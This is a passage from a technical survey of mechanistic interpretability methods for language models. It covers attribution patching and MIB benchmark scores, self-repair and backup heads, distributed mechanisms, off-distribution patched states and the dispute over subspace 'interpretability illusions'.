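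These methods don't find groups, because each estimates the effect of patching one component while the others stay in their host state. A group's score is therefore the sum of its members' scores. Detecting cooperation or overlap requires terms for pairs of components, and computing all of them takes about as much computation as a search over pairs. Attribution patching can still provide a shortlist of components, which the experimenter can combine into groups and patch exactly.

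### Results on MIB

*MIB* compares such methods on four tasks: naming the indirect object, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each method ranks the model's components or connections. The benchmark then keeps the top share $k$ as a circuit $C_k$, patches everything else from a counterfactual prompt, and computes

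$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full model and $\emptyset$ the model with everything patched. This is the recovery formula applied to a circuit. MIB averages it over circuit sizes in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A high CPR means the method finds components that help the task, and a low CMD means its circuits behave like the full model.

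*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on MIB's private test set. The table shows two models.

| Method | CMD: names, GPT-2 | CMD: names, Qwen | CMD: colours, Qwen | CPR: names, GPT-2 | CPR: names, Qwen | CPR: colours, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
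| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG with stable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

The method with stable edges drops connections whose scores change sign between samples of the data. The hybrid ensemble averages three versions of EAP with edge pruning, which learns a mask over the connections. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that the ensemble had the best overall score on the leaderboard in October 2025, but its reported scores cover only the two smallest models.

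Exact patching of every edge did not always perform best. On the names task, its CPR was 2.30 in GPT-2 but only 1.21 in Qwen, below EAP-IG. *MIB* suggests two reasons. Exact patching was so slow that it was run on fewer examples, and it measures each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. If the second reason is right, better estimates of single-edge effects will not be enough to find groups.

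*Matryoshka attribution* (autumn 2026) learns its scores by training on MIB's tasks, while *Slaying the Hydra* (autumn 2026) accounts for interactions during the search. *Slaying the Hydra* compared the two methods on MIB and found that faithfulness rose slightly faster with circuit size for Matryoshka attribution than for the untuned circuits from its own method. It adds that Matryoshka attribution optimises for what this comparison measures.

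A CPR above 1 is an overshoot, like a recovery above 100%, and does not indicate a better explanation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same method. For EAP-IG, a faithfulness score based on the output distribution ranked the worse circuit higher in 24.4% of pairs, and in 46.2% when the replacement values were means. MIB contains no recurrent or hybrid models, so its ranking may not apply to them.

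### Getting at the activations

Zeng and colleagues patched mixer outputs with forward hooks, which are functions that run whenever a module finishes. Hooks work on any model, but *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) notes that ad hoc hooks slow the model down and interfere with compiled code. Liu used TransformerLens, a library that reimplements models with named access points, and so did Zhang and Wang. *nnterp* (2025) instead uses the NNsight library to work on the original Hugging Face models, and gives module inputs and outputs the same names across architectures. *CircuitKIT* (2026) includes EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP, and recommends EAP-IG as the default.

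Recurrent states are harder to access than module outputs. For speed, a recurrent mixer usually processes many tokens inside one fused kernel, a single GPU program that returns the outputs and the final state. Hooks therefore never receive the states after intermediate tokens, and the layer overwrites those states in place, as *PrefixChain* (2026) points out.

The simplest solution is to stop the run at the token of interest and save the state there, as Zeng and colleagues did at the second-to-last token. Afendulev and colleagues restore a state by passing it to the kernel as the initial state, which avoids feeding in the remaining tokens one at a time. They also run each model under the library version its code was written for, because a mismatch can produce fluent but meaningless text without raising an error.

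## Mechanisms spread over many components

Suppose eight heads in one attention layer each add 0.5 to the margin between the logits of "wood" and "steel" when their outputs are switched from corrupted to clean, and later layers do not alter this change. The margin is −2 with all eight outputs corrupted and +2 with all eight clean. With $k$ clean heads, the margin is $-2 + 0.5k$ and the recovery is $k/8$.

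| Clean heads | Margin | Recovery | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | 0% | steel |
| 1 | −1.5 | 12.5% | steel |
| 4 | 0.0 | 50% | tie |
| 5 | +0.5 | 62.5% | wood |
| 8 | +2.0 | 100% | wood |

A sweep that patches one head at a time and counts changed answers scores zero for all eight heads. Patching any five heads together changes the answer, but there are 56 ways to choose five heads from eight, so finding one such set does not show that its heads matter more than the others. Patching the mixer's output replaces all eight heads' contributions at once and recovers the full effect.

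Heads that contribute equal shares look unequal when the experimenter measures the probability of "wood" against "steel". The first head restored recovers 8% of the gap, and the fifth adds 16%. Prompts also differ in how close they are to a tie. On a prompt with a corrupted margin of −0.4, restoring one head is enough to change the answer, so a head that changes 10% of answers may do so because those prompts were close to a tie.

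### Different mechanisms with the same endpoints

Several other arrangements produce the same total change of 4 logits but respond differently to single patches.

| Mechanism | Restore one component in the corrupted run | Corrupt one component in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Eight equal shares | 12.5% recovery | 12.5% damage |
| Eight spare copies, any one of which is enough | 100% recovery | No damage |
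| A chain of eight links, one per layer | 100% at the last link, 0% to 100% at earlier ones | 100% damage |
| Six heads that add 1 each and two that subtract 1 each | +25% or −25% | 25% damage or a 25% gain |
| One feature that eight heads write jointly | 12.5% recovery | 12.5% damage |

In a chain, restoring an early link helps only if the corrupted prompt still supplies the other inputs the later links require. This condition does not hold for the S-inhibition head L8H6 in GPT-2 small, which is why it had the largest noising effect of any head but no useful denoising effect. The damage from the eight links adds up to 800%, so the percentages do not measure each link's share of a total.

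When two of the eight heads oppose the other six, restoring only the six helpful heads gives 150% recovery. The average over all eight is still 12.5%, the same as when every head contributes equally, so reporting only the average hides the opposition.

Real mechanisms can combine these patterns. For example, the larger Qwen3.5 hybrids spread one lookup over several groups of layers, and each group is a set of mixers that work together.

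### Early work on self-repair

The spare copies in the table are fixed, but later components in a trained model may change their output when an earlier one is missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's importance by its direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the top answer's logit through the unembedding alone. The total effect is the change in that logit when an output from another prompt replaces the layer's own and all later layers recompute.

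For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though the replacement also deprives later layers of useful input. When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs lowered the top answer's logit less than before. In the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. The model showed this backup behaviour even though it was trained without dropout, the random switching-off of units during training that Kevin Wang and colleagues had suggested might cause it.

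A toy model shows two reasons the output can stay the same when a component is removed. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the component's contribution, normally equal to some input $u$, and $f$ is the contribution of a later component. The experimenter sets $x$ to zero. If the later component is a backup, $f$ is 0 while $x = u$ and becomes $u$ when $x$ is set to zero, so $y$ stays at $u$. If the later component always erases $x$ completely, $f = -x$ throughout, so removing $x$ also removes the erasure and $y$ stays at zero.

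Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where DE is the head's direct effect on the correct token. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many late heads showed self-repair on average, in models from several families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original contribution.

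Part of it needs no response from any later head or MLP. The final normalisation divides the stream by its size $S$, and removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. With $S'$ as the size after removal,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing that contribution shrinks the stream so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

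They also traced erasure to individual MLP neurons. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, deleting the head lowers the logit by only $0.3x$. A few neurons often accounted for much of the erasure, but which ones varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

### Removing the primary heads first

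A backup that does nothing until another component fails poses a problem for any search in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* shows this with an output proportional to

$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

where $q$ is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are missing, and $b$ is the backup's activation. With $q = 1$, changing $b$ has no effect and the gradient for $b$ is zero. A unit that is never used gives the same readings.

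The proposed method therefore removes a known primary set $S$ and looks for components whose importance grows. If $z_M$ stands for the logits after removing the set $M$, the score of a component $u$ is

$$\mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability. Subtracting the second term prevents a head that was already important from ranking as a backup.

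The main test used the three name movers of the indirect-object circuit as the primary set and the circuit's eight documented backups as the heads to find. The score ranked a random backup above a random other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best attribution method on the intact model. Its top eight heads included four of the backups. Removing other sets of three heads instead, matched for damage and depth, lowered the 94.1% to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing.

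To test whether the eight backups compensate for the loss of the name movers, the experimenters removed the name movers and fixed the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57 logits. Freezing the method's own top eight lowered it by 0.90, while freezing random sets of eight lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread.

The name movers had contributed 2.52 logits directly, but removing them lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backups raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, and the other 133 heads had a slightly larger rise, from −0.77 to +0.39. So about half of the compensation among the heads came from outside the documented backups, and much of that half came from those 133 heads no longer reducing the margin on net.

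Evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across four sets of primary heads in GPT-2 small, the score correlated positively but weakly with repair measured by freezing, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. In eight other models, removing the method's chosen heads along with the main induction heads did more damage than removing random ones. In five of the eight, it also did more damage than the simpler choice of removing the next-strongest induction heads. The method also requires someone to supply the primary set.

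### Compensation as a standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later units always push against the answer, in proportion to the signal from an earlier component. Removing that component stops the opposition, and they say experimenters mistake this for a repair, although nothing has switched on.

The test used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which judged statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the difference between the two verdicts.

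Instead of deleting the core, they moved its activation along a line between its values on the two prompts. Let $m$ be the average of those values and $\Delta$ the partner's value minus the original's. The activation at dose $\lambda$ is

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

The core has its clean value at $\lambda = 1$, carries no information about the verdict at $\lambda = 0$, and has the partner's value at $\lambda = -1$, as in an ordinary patch.

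Any other replacement value $v$ also lies on this axis, at $\lambda = 2(m - v)/\Delta$. Suppose the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the partner. Setting it to zero gives $\lambda = -2$, which goes well past the partner's value instead of only removing the signal. If the two activations are 3 and 2.5, setting the activation to zero gives $\lambda = -11$. Deletion can therefore produce very different values of $\lambda$ on different prompts, which may be one reason why self-repair looks so noisy.

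At each dose, the team measured how much a later unit $r$ supported the correct verdict, by patching that unit from the partner prompt with the core's dose applied there too. The support was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A unit is a counterweight if its $\gamma_r$ is negative, meaning that its support rises as the core's signal falls, and a relay if its $\gamma_r$ is positive, meaning that it passes the signal on. On true statements, the fitted line for one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B gives −2.94 logits at the core's clean value, −1.78 at the midpoint and −0.62 at the partner's value. This neuron opposes the verdict at all three values, but it is a counterweight because swapping the core raises its contribution by 2.3 logits.

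Of the 81 later units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. In the indirect-object circuit, where the core was the two name movers in layer 9, seven of the ten later heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The negative name mover L10H7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times the size of the next largest.

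These results have substantial limits. The main experiments cover one task at a single answer position. The team chose the 81 units because their output weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about models in general. Most units also departed from the linear trend once the dose passed −1, and deleting a unit often produces a dose in that range.

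The straight line is an approximation. Ahmad and colleagues fitted it at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. The predicted doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve would predict the results reasonably well. A quadratic reduced the squared error about sixfold.

Ahmad and colleagues found that renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the neurons they audited. This does not refute Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, which came from deleting values rather than swapping them. Swapping a value does not necessarily shrink the residual stream as deleting it does, and Ahmad and colleagues say that their check does not apply to deletion.

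### What would separate the two accounts

The two accounts disagree about whether such a head is dormant in the intact model, like a backup, or already active, like a counterweight. A negative slope alone is not enough to settle this, because a head whose support rises steadily from 0.07 to 0.21 as the name movers fail has a negative slope even though it never opposes the answer. Ahmad and colleagues would count the part that depends on the core as opposition, while *Conditional Co-Ablation* would call the same rise recruitment.

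Those figures belong to L10H6, which *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents as a typical dormant backup. In the main fit by Ahmad and colleagues, this head's slope was too small to distinguish from zero, though all ten heads passed with the reference set another way. The interventions also differed, since one study deleted three name movers while the other swapped the outputs of two and left the third, L10H0, in place. Running both interventions on the same prompts and primary set would remove this confusion.

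The response to partial removal counts against a simple switch. *Conditional Co-Ablation* scaled the name movers down in quarter steps and measured how much the margin fell when one documented backup was also missing. The average losses were 0.047, 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, almost exactly a straight line. But many switches with different thresholds can also average out to a straight line, so distinguishing them from a gradual response requires curves for single heads on single prompts.

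Raising the core's signal above its clean value would be a sharper test, because a counterweight should then push harder against the answer while a dormant backup should stay inactive. Ahmad and colleagues did not test values above the clean one. Rushing and Nanda ran a similar test by adding a head's output back into the stream it reads from. One head in GPT-2 medium then wrote less, in proportion to the amount added, but other heads wrote more.

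Deleting the later unit from the intact model should improve the answer if the unit opposes it and leave the answer unchanged if the unit is dormant. On current evidence, a graded response seems more likely than a switch in the indirect-object circuit. However, opposition present in the intact model does not explain all of the compensation, because the documented backups as a group already supported the answer before the removal and supported it more afterward.

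### Features that several heads write together

A behaviour may also seem scattered because heads are the wrong units of analysis. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a layer spreads one attention computation over several heads and uses each head for several computations.

Take two heads that attend to "wood" and "steel". Head A gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and head B gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Neither head isolates "wood", but the combination

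$$1.75\,(0.7,\ 0.3) - 0.75\,(0.3,\ 0.7) = (1,\ 0)$$

does. If a later module responds to this combination, patching A alone also brings in some of "steel", which B would normally cancel. A sweep over heads might then list B as opposing the answer, although B makes the combination more precise.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe early work at Anthropic on this problem. Their multitoken transcoders learn features that can draw on several positions, and each feature has its own weights for combining the attention patterns of the layer's heads. The researchers ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

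*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads. Few are active at once, and each can write in only one direction. Some reproduce part of an original head's work, and others collect a computation that several original heads share. The paper reports that the small heads are about as easy to interpret as the features of a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for splitting activations into features, and better for finding circuits whose features several heads compute together. Patching inside the replacement tests the replacement rather than the original layer, so findings need to be confirmed in the original.

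Other methods split up the attention score instead of the output. If the stream at the querying position is a sum of features $f_a$ and the stream at the other position is a sum of features $g_b$, then, leaving aside normalisation and position,

$$q \cdot k = \sum_{a,b} (W_Q f_a) \cdot (W_K g_b)$$

Each term is the amount that one pair of features adds to the score. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds this information to attribution graphs, which map how features affect one another and the output. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* finds groups of directions in the space shared by queries and keys that correspond to categories of meaning and to binding. The head is still a useful unit for some purposes, and *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for studying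 heads one at a time.

A patch at the mixer's output can test for joint writing without assigning credit to heads. If $f$ is a unit vector for the suspected feature, the patch replaces only that part of the output:

$$m_t^{\text{patched}} = m_t^{\text{host}} + f f^{\top}\big(m_t^{\text{donor}} - m_t^{\text{host}}\big)$$

In the eight-head example, replacing the direction $f$ recovers 100% if all eight heads write along $f$. If each head writes its evidence in a direction orthogonal to the others, replacing one direction recovers 12.5%. Patching whole heads gives the same result in both cases. The test also works for recurrent mixers, but the experimenter has to obtain $f$ from another source, such as a sparse autoencoder.

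### Testing the label "distributed"

Researchers often call a behaviour distributed when patching one layer at a time recovers little. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, based a classification on this practice. They rewrote 677 school mathematics problems without changing the meaning, by replacing names or rephrasing numbers, for example by writing "$5" as "5 dollars". Three models answered the original version correctly but the rewritten version incorrectly on between 28.8% and 45.1% of the problems.

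For 60 such failures per model, they copied the stream from the original problem into the rewritten one, one layer at a time, at the token positions that diverged. They also set the outputs of individual attention modules and MLPs to zero. The table shows how many failures at least one layer repaired.

| Model | Patching the stream | Zeroing one attention module | Zeroing one MLP | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
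| Llama-3-8B | 43 of 60 | Not compared for the label | 46 of 60 | Localized |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 60 | 27 of 60 | 21 of 60 | Distributed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 29 of 60 | Entangled |

A failure type is labeled localized if recovery is above 50%. If recovery is below 10%, it is labeled distributed when zeroing attention repairs more failures than zeroing MLPs, and entangled when zeroing MLPs repairs more.

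The zero for Qwen is suspicious. When a name swap leaves the number of tokens unchanged, patching the changed tokens in the earliest layers should give high recovery in any model, because it nearly restores the original problem. Rephrasing a number can change the count or order of tokens, and Han and colleagues do not describe how they matched positions. The patches may have missed the relevant positions or put vectors in the wrong ones, and tokeniser differences could make this worse in some models than in others.

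The zeroing results do not fit the labels well either, since removing a single MLP corrected almost half of Qwen's failures. But this is weak evidence that those failures have one location, because Qwen has 28 layers to try. If zeroing a layer corrected an answer by chance 2% of the time, at least one layer would succeed on 43% of problems. Zeroing layers on problems that the model fails in both versions would help estimate how often such chance corrections occur. The distinction between the distributed and entangled labels depends on differences of six and five problems, each only about one standard error if the counts were independent.

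Han and colleagues defend the labels by showing that they predict how hard the failures are to repair. Adding a correction vector to the stream fixed 12.2% of failures in Llama, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. But each label applies to only one model, so any other difference between the models could explain this order.

Low recovery in a single-layer sweep has many possible causes besides a mechanism that is spread out, and each calls for its own measurement.

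| Other explanation | Measurement that would rule it out |
|---|---|
| The patch misses positions or misaligns them | Restore the changed embeddings, then the stream at every position; both must recover 100% when the prompts align |
| The score counts only changed answers | Record the logit difference, which would show 12.5% per head in the eight-head example |
| The answer takes many tokens to write | Feed in the correct answer and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens |
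| Each failure has one location, but it varies between prompts | Make a map for each prompt, and test its best layer on a reworded copy |
| The component needs a partner that is still corrupted | Noise it in the clean run, and restore it together with likely partners |
| Later components cancel the effect | Hold later components at their values from the unpatched host run and repeat the patch |
| Components inside the patched module oppose one another | Patch its heads or feature directions separately and keep the signs |
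| Neighbouring layers rebuild the host's version | Patch the layers as a group, with control groups of the same size |

A sweep that removes one component at a time misses spare copies, so the experimenter has to remove the suspected copies together.

An experimenter can test whether a mechanism consists of many small contributions by restoring its components in several random orders and plotting the recovery after each step. If the contributions are equal and additive, every order gives nearly the same straight line. If the components include redundant copies, recovery jumps when the first copy is restored. If some components oppose others, the curve rises and falls differently in each order.

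## Patches that put the model in states it would not reach

Restoring a mechanism's components one by one puts the model in states where some components are clean and others corrupted. No prompt produces such a mixture, and almost every patch creates one to some degree. Treating the result as evidence about the ordinary model therefore requires assuming that the later layers process the mixed state as they would a normal one. If they don't, the output may change for reasons unrelated to how the model usually does the task.

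### Natural parts in an unnatural combination

Suppose two mixers both write the queried key to the stream at the last position, as +1 for mango and −1 for cherry. Ordinary prompts give (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but patching only one mixer gives (1, −1). Each value is ordinary on its own, but the two never disagreed during training, so there is no guarantee that the later layers will respond sensibly.

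Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that it is hard to keep patched activations within the set that occurs naturally. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin, combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.41r$ from its centre. Patches are guaranteed to stay in the natural set only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every combination of values of the others. The same argument applies to module outputs joined into one long vector. The outputs would have to vary independently, which is unlikely when all the modules process the same prompt.

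A patch also affects the parts of the stream it does not replace, because normalisation divides the whole stream by its size before each module. Suppose the host's stream consists of evidence for "wood", with length 3, and the output of one mixer, with length 4. This output and all the replacements below are at right angles to the evidence.

| Replacement for the mixer's output | Size of the stream | Evidence after normalisation |
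|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 0.60 |
| A donor vector of length 4 | 5.00 | 0.60 |
| A donor vector of length 12 | 12.37 | 0.24 |
| Mean of eight vectors of length 4, at right angles to one another | 3.32 | 0.90 |
| Zero | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Deleting the mixer's output increases the evidence that later modules receive by two thirds, although the deletion did not touch the evidence.

Zero is usually the riskiest replacement for a module's output. Part of that output is often the same on every prompt, and the later layers learned to work with that part present. Zero can also lie far beyond the partner prompt's value on the dose axis of Ahmad and colleagues. A model can then fail at a task that the removed mixers did little to compute, as with the early layers of Qwen3.5-9B.

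Replacing an activation with its mean preserves the part that is constant across inputs, but the average of several natural states may not be a natural state. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* warns that averaging activations from high-confidence and low-confidence answers does not encode medium confidence, just as averaging the word vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" does not give "mediocre".

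### How common divergence is

Grant and colleagues tested three kinds of intervention on language models. One adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. Another replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder. The third is a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find directions along which a patch makes the model behave as if a variable had its donor value.

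The paper measures the earth mover's distance between patched and natural activations, which is roughly the average distance the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. The paper does not conclude that the methods are invalid. None of the three swaps in a whole activation from another prompt, so the measurements give little evidence about how far an ordinary port patch moves activations from natural ones.

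### Harmless and harmful divergence

Some divergence has no consequences. Let $\psi$ be the computation from the patched layer to the output, and $X$ a set of natural activations. Grant and colleagues call a change $v$ behaviourally null if it belongs to

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \ \text{for all } x \in X \,\}$$

Whether such a change matters depends on what the experimenter wants to conclude. It is harmless for a claim about $\psi$ as a whole, but it may be harmful for a claim about a module inside $\psi$, because that module's output can change even if a later module cancels the change.

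Their example of a harmful case is a network with four inputs and three hidden units that output zero when their input is negative. The network answers A if the hidden units' outputs add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. The patch adds the average difference between the A states and the B states, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Inputs | Hidden units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
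| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A states | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The patch changes both answers to A, as the experimenter hoped. But the output alone does not show that in case 1 the change comes entirely from the third hidden unit, which is inactive in every natural state. That unit subtracts the fourth input, and the patch makes the fourth input negative, which never happens naturally.

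The last row, computed with the same weights, shows what can happen under mean replacement. The average of the two A states scores zero, so the network does not classify it as A.

A patch can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add to the network a context value that favours a third answer, C. After the patch in case 1, the network answers A when this value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the patch, the network never answers C when the value is below 1. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would think the patch had no side effects.

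### Training patches to stay close

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training objective of DAS. If $\hat{h}$ is the patched activation and $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$ is the average of natural activations that have the intended values of the variables, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\mathrm{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\mathrm{CL}})$$

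In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding this term with a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering the success rate of the patches. On synthetic activations with ten classes, a version of the term used on its own cut the distance along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, and success rates were above 99% with or without it. Directions learned with the term also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. Across 30 training runs, the distance explained 73% of the variance in how well the directions worked on those classes.

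This method is promising for learned directions, though the transfer results come only from synthetic data. Grant and colleagues also stress that a smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways. The training target is an average, and their own network shows that an average can fall outside the class it represents. The method does not apply to a plain swap of a whole activation, because a swap has nothing to train.

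### A direction that wakes a dormant pathway

In the best-known case of a misleading patch, only the part of an activation that lies along a single chosen direction is replaced, as in the patch for features that several heads write together. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) call this case an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which first appeared under the same title as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023).

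A toy network copies a number $x$. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is their sum with weights 0, 2 and 1. The first unit is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero. Only the third unit copies $x$ to the output.

If the host has $x = 1$ and the donor has $x = 5$, they are at (1, 0) and (5, 0) in the plane of the first two units. Patching along the diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ moves the host to (3, 2). The third unit still holds 1, so the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as the donor's. The patch used the prompts' difference in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the dormant second unit, and this changed the output. Replacing both units completely would give (5, 0) and leave the output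 at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the sentence about John and Mary. The prompts differed only in the order of the two names, and a successful patch would make the model answer with the repeated name. They used DAS to learn one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that does not affect later computation. For the residual stream, they approximated this as the part that does not affect the name movers' queries.

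| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, all hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Stream, direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction had a substantial effect, even though replacing all the hidden activations slightly favored the original answer. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect. An MLP with random weights even had a direction with a stronger effect, so the existence of such a direction is little evidence of what the MLP has learned.

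They expect the problem to be common wherever an MLP lies between two components that communicate through the stream. The MLP's hidden layer is wide enough to contain some information about whatever is in the stream, and its output weights can write in nearly any direction, including the one the later component uses.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion" and see these cases as facts about distributed representations. They argue that, by the proposed test, good explanations would also count as illusions. In the toy network, for example, the true direction is (0, 0, 1). Subtracting its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the effect.

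The 20% depends on leaving that remainder shorter than a unit vector. Rescaling it to length 1 gives the full output of 5, whereas Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger. The rescaled remainder of the misleading diagonal also gives 5, because the two remainders point the same way. The test therefore fails to separate the two directions in this example with or without rescaling, which supports the reply's broader point.

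They make two objections to the experiments. The first is that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. I find this less convincing than the second, because counting changed answers misses partial shifts, and a single MLP can mislead someone who ranks components by logit difference without changing any answers. The second objection concerns a further experiment on facts in GPT-2 XL, where answers did change. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so a direction may do no more than return the donor's answer, and would probably fail on other facts.

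Makelov, Lange and Nanda do not seem to have published a separate rejoinder, but they commented on a draft of the reply. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 version of the original paper. That version keeps the word "illusion" but adds that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. It recommends searching in the residual stream and checking more than the final output.

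The two sides agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patches along the learned directions succeeded in 70% of cases in the layer-8 stream and 4% in the MLP. The two sides disagree about which claims a successful patch supports. The MLP direction can be used to control the output to some extent, but a researcher who used it to find where GPT-2 normally carries the order of the names would pick the wrong module.

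### What replacing a whole port vector avoids

Patching a whole port vector inserts a value from a real run, so a direction that is dormant on every prompt stays dormant. In the toy network, this patch moves the state to (5, 0), which has no effect. Patching only one feature direction in a mixer's output can activate a dormant direction, even though that output is a port.

The unnatural combination can still arise between modules. Grant and colleagues give an example with four numbers that works equally well if the first two are the outputs of two modules:

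$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

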